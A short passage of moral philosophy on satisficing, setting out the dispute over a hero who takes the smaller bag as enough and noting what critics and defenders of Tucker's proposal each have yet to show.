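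Critics and defenders of satisficing still disagree about the hero who leaves the larger bag and gives no reason except that the smaller one is enough. Critics think he has made a mistake, because he has less than he could have had and gained nothing in exchange. On Tucker's proposal he has made no mistake, because a person is not required to improve his own life further once he is doing well. Neither side has proved its claim about where that requirement ends. Critics would have to show that a person owes it to himself to take every free improvement, however well off he already is, while defenders would have to explain why an improvement just below the threshold is required when a much larger one above it is optional.
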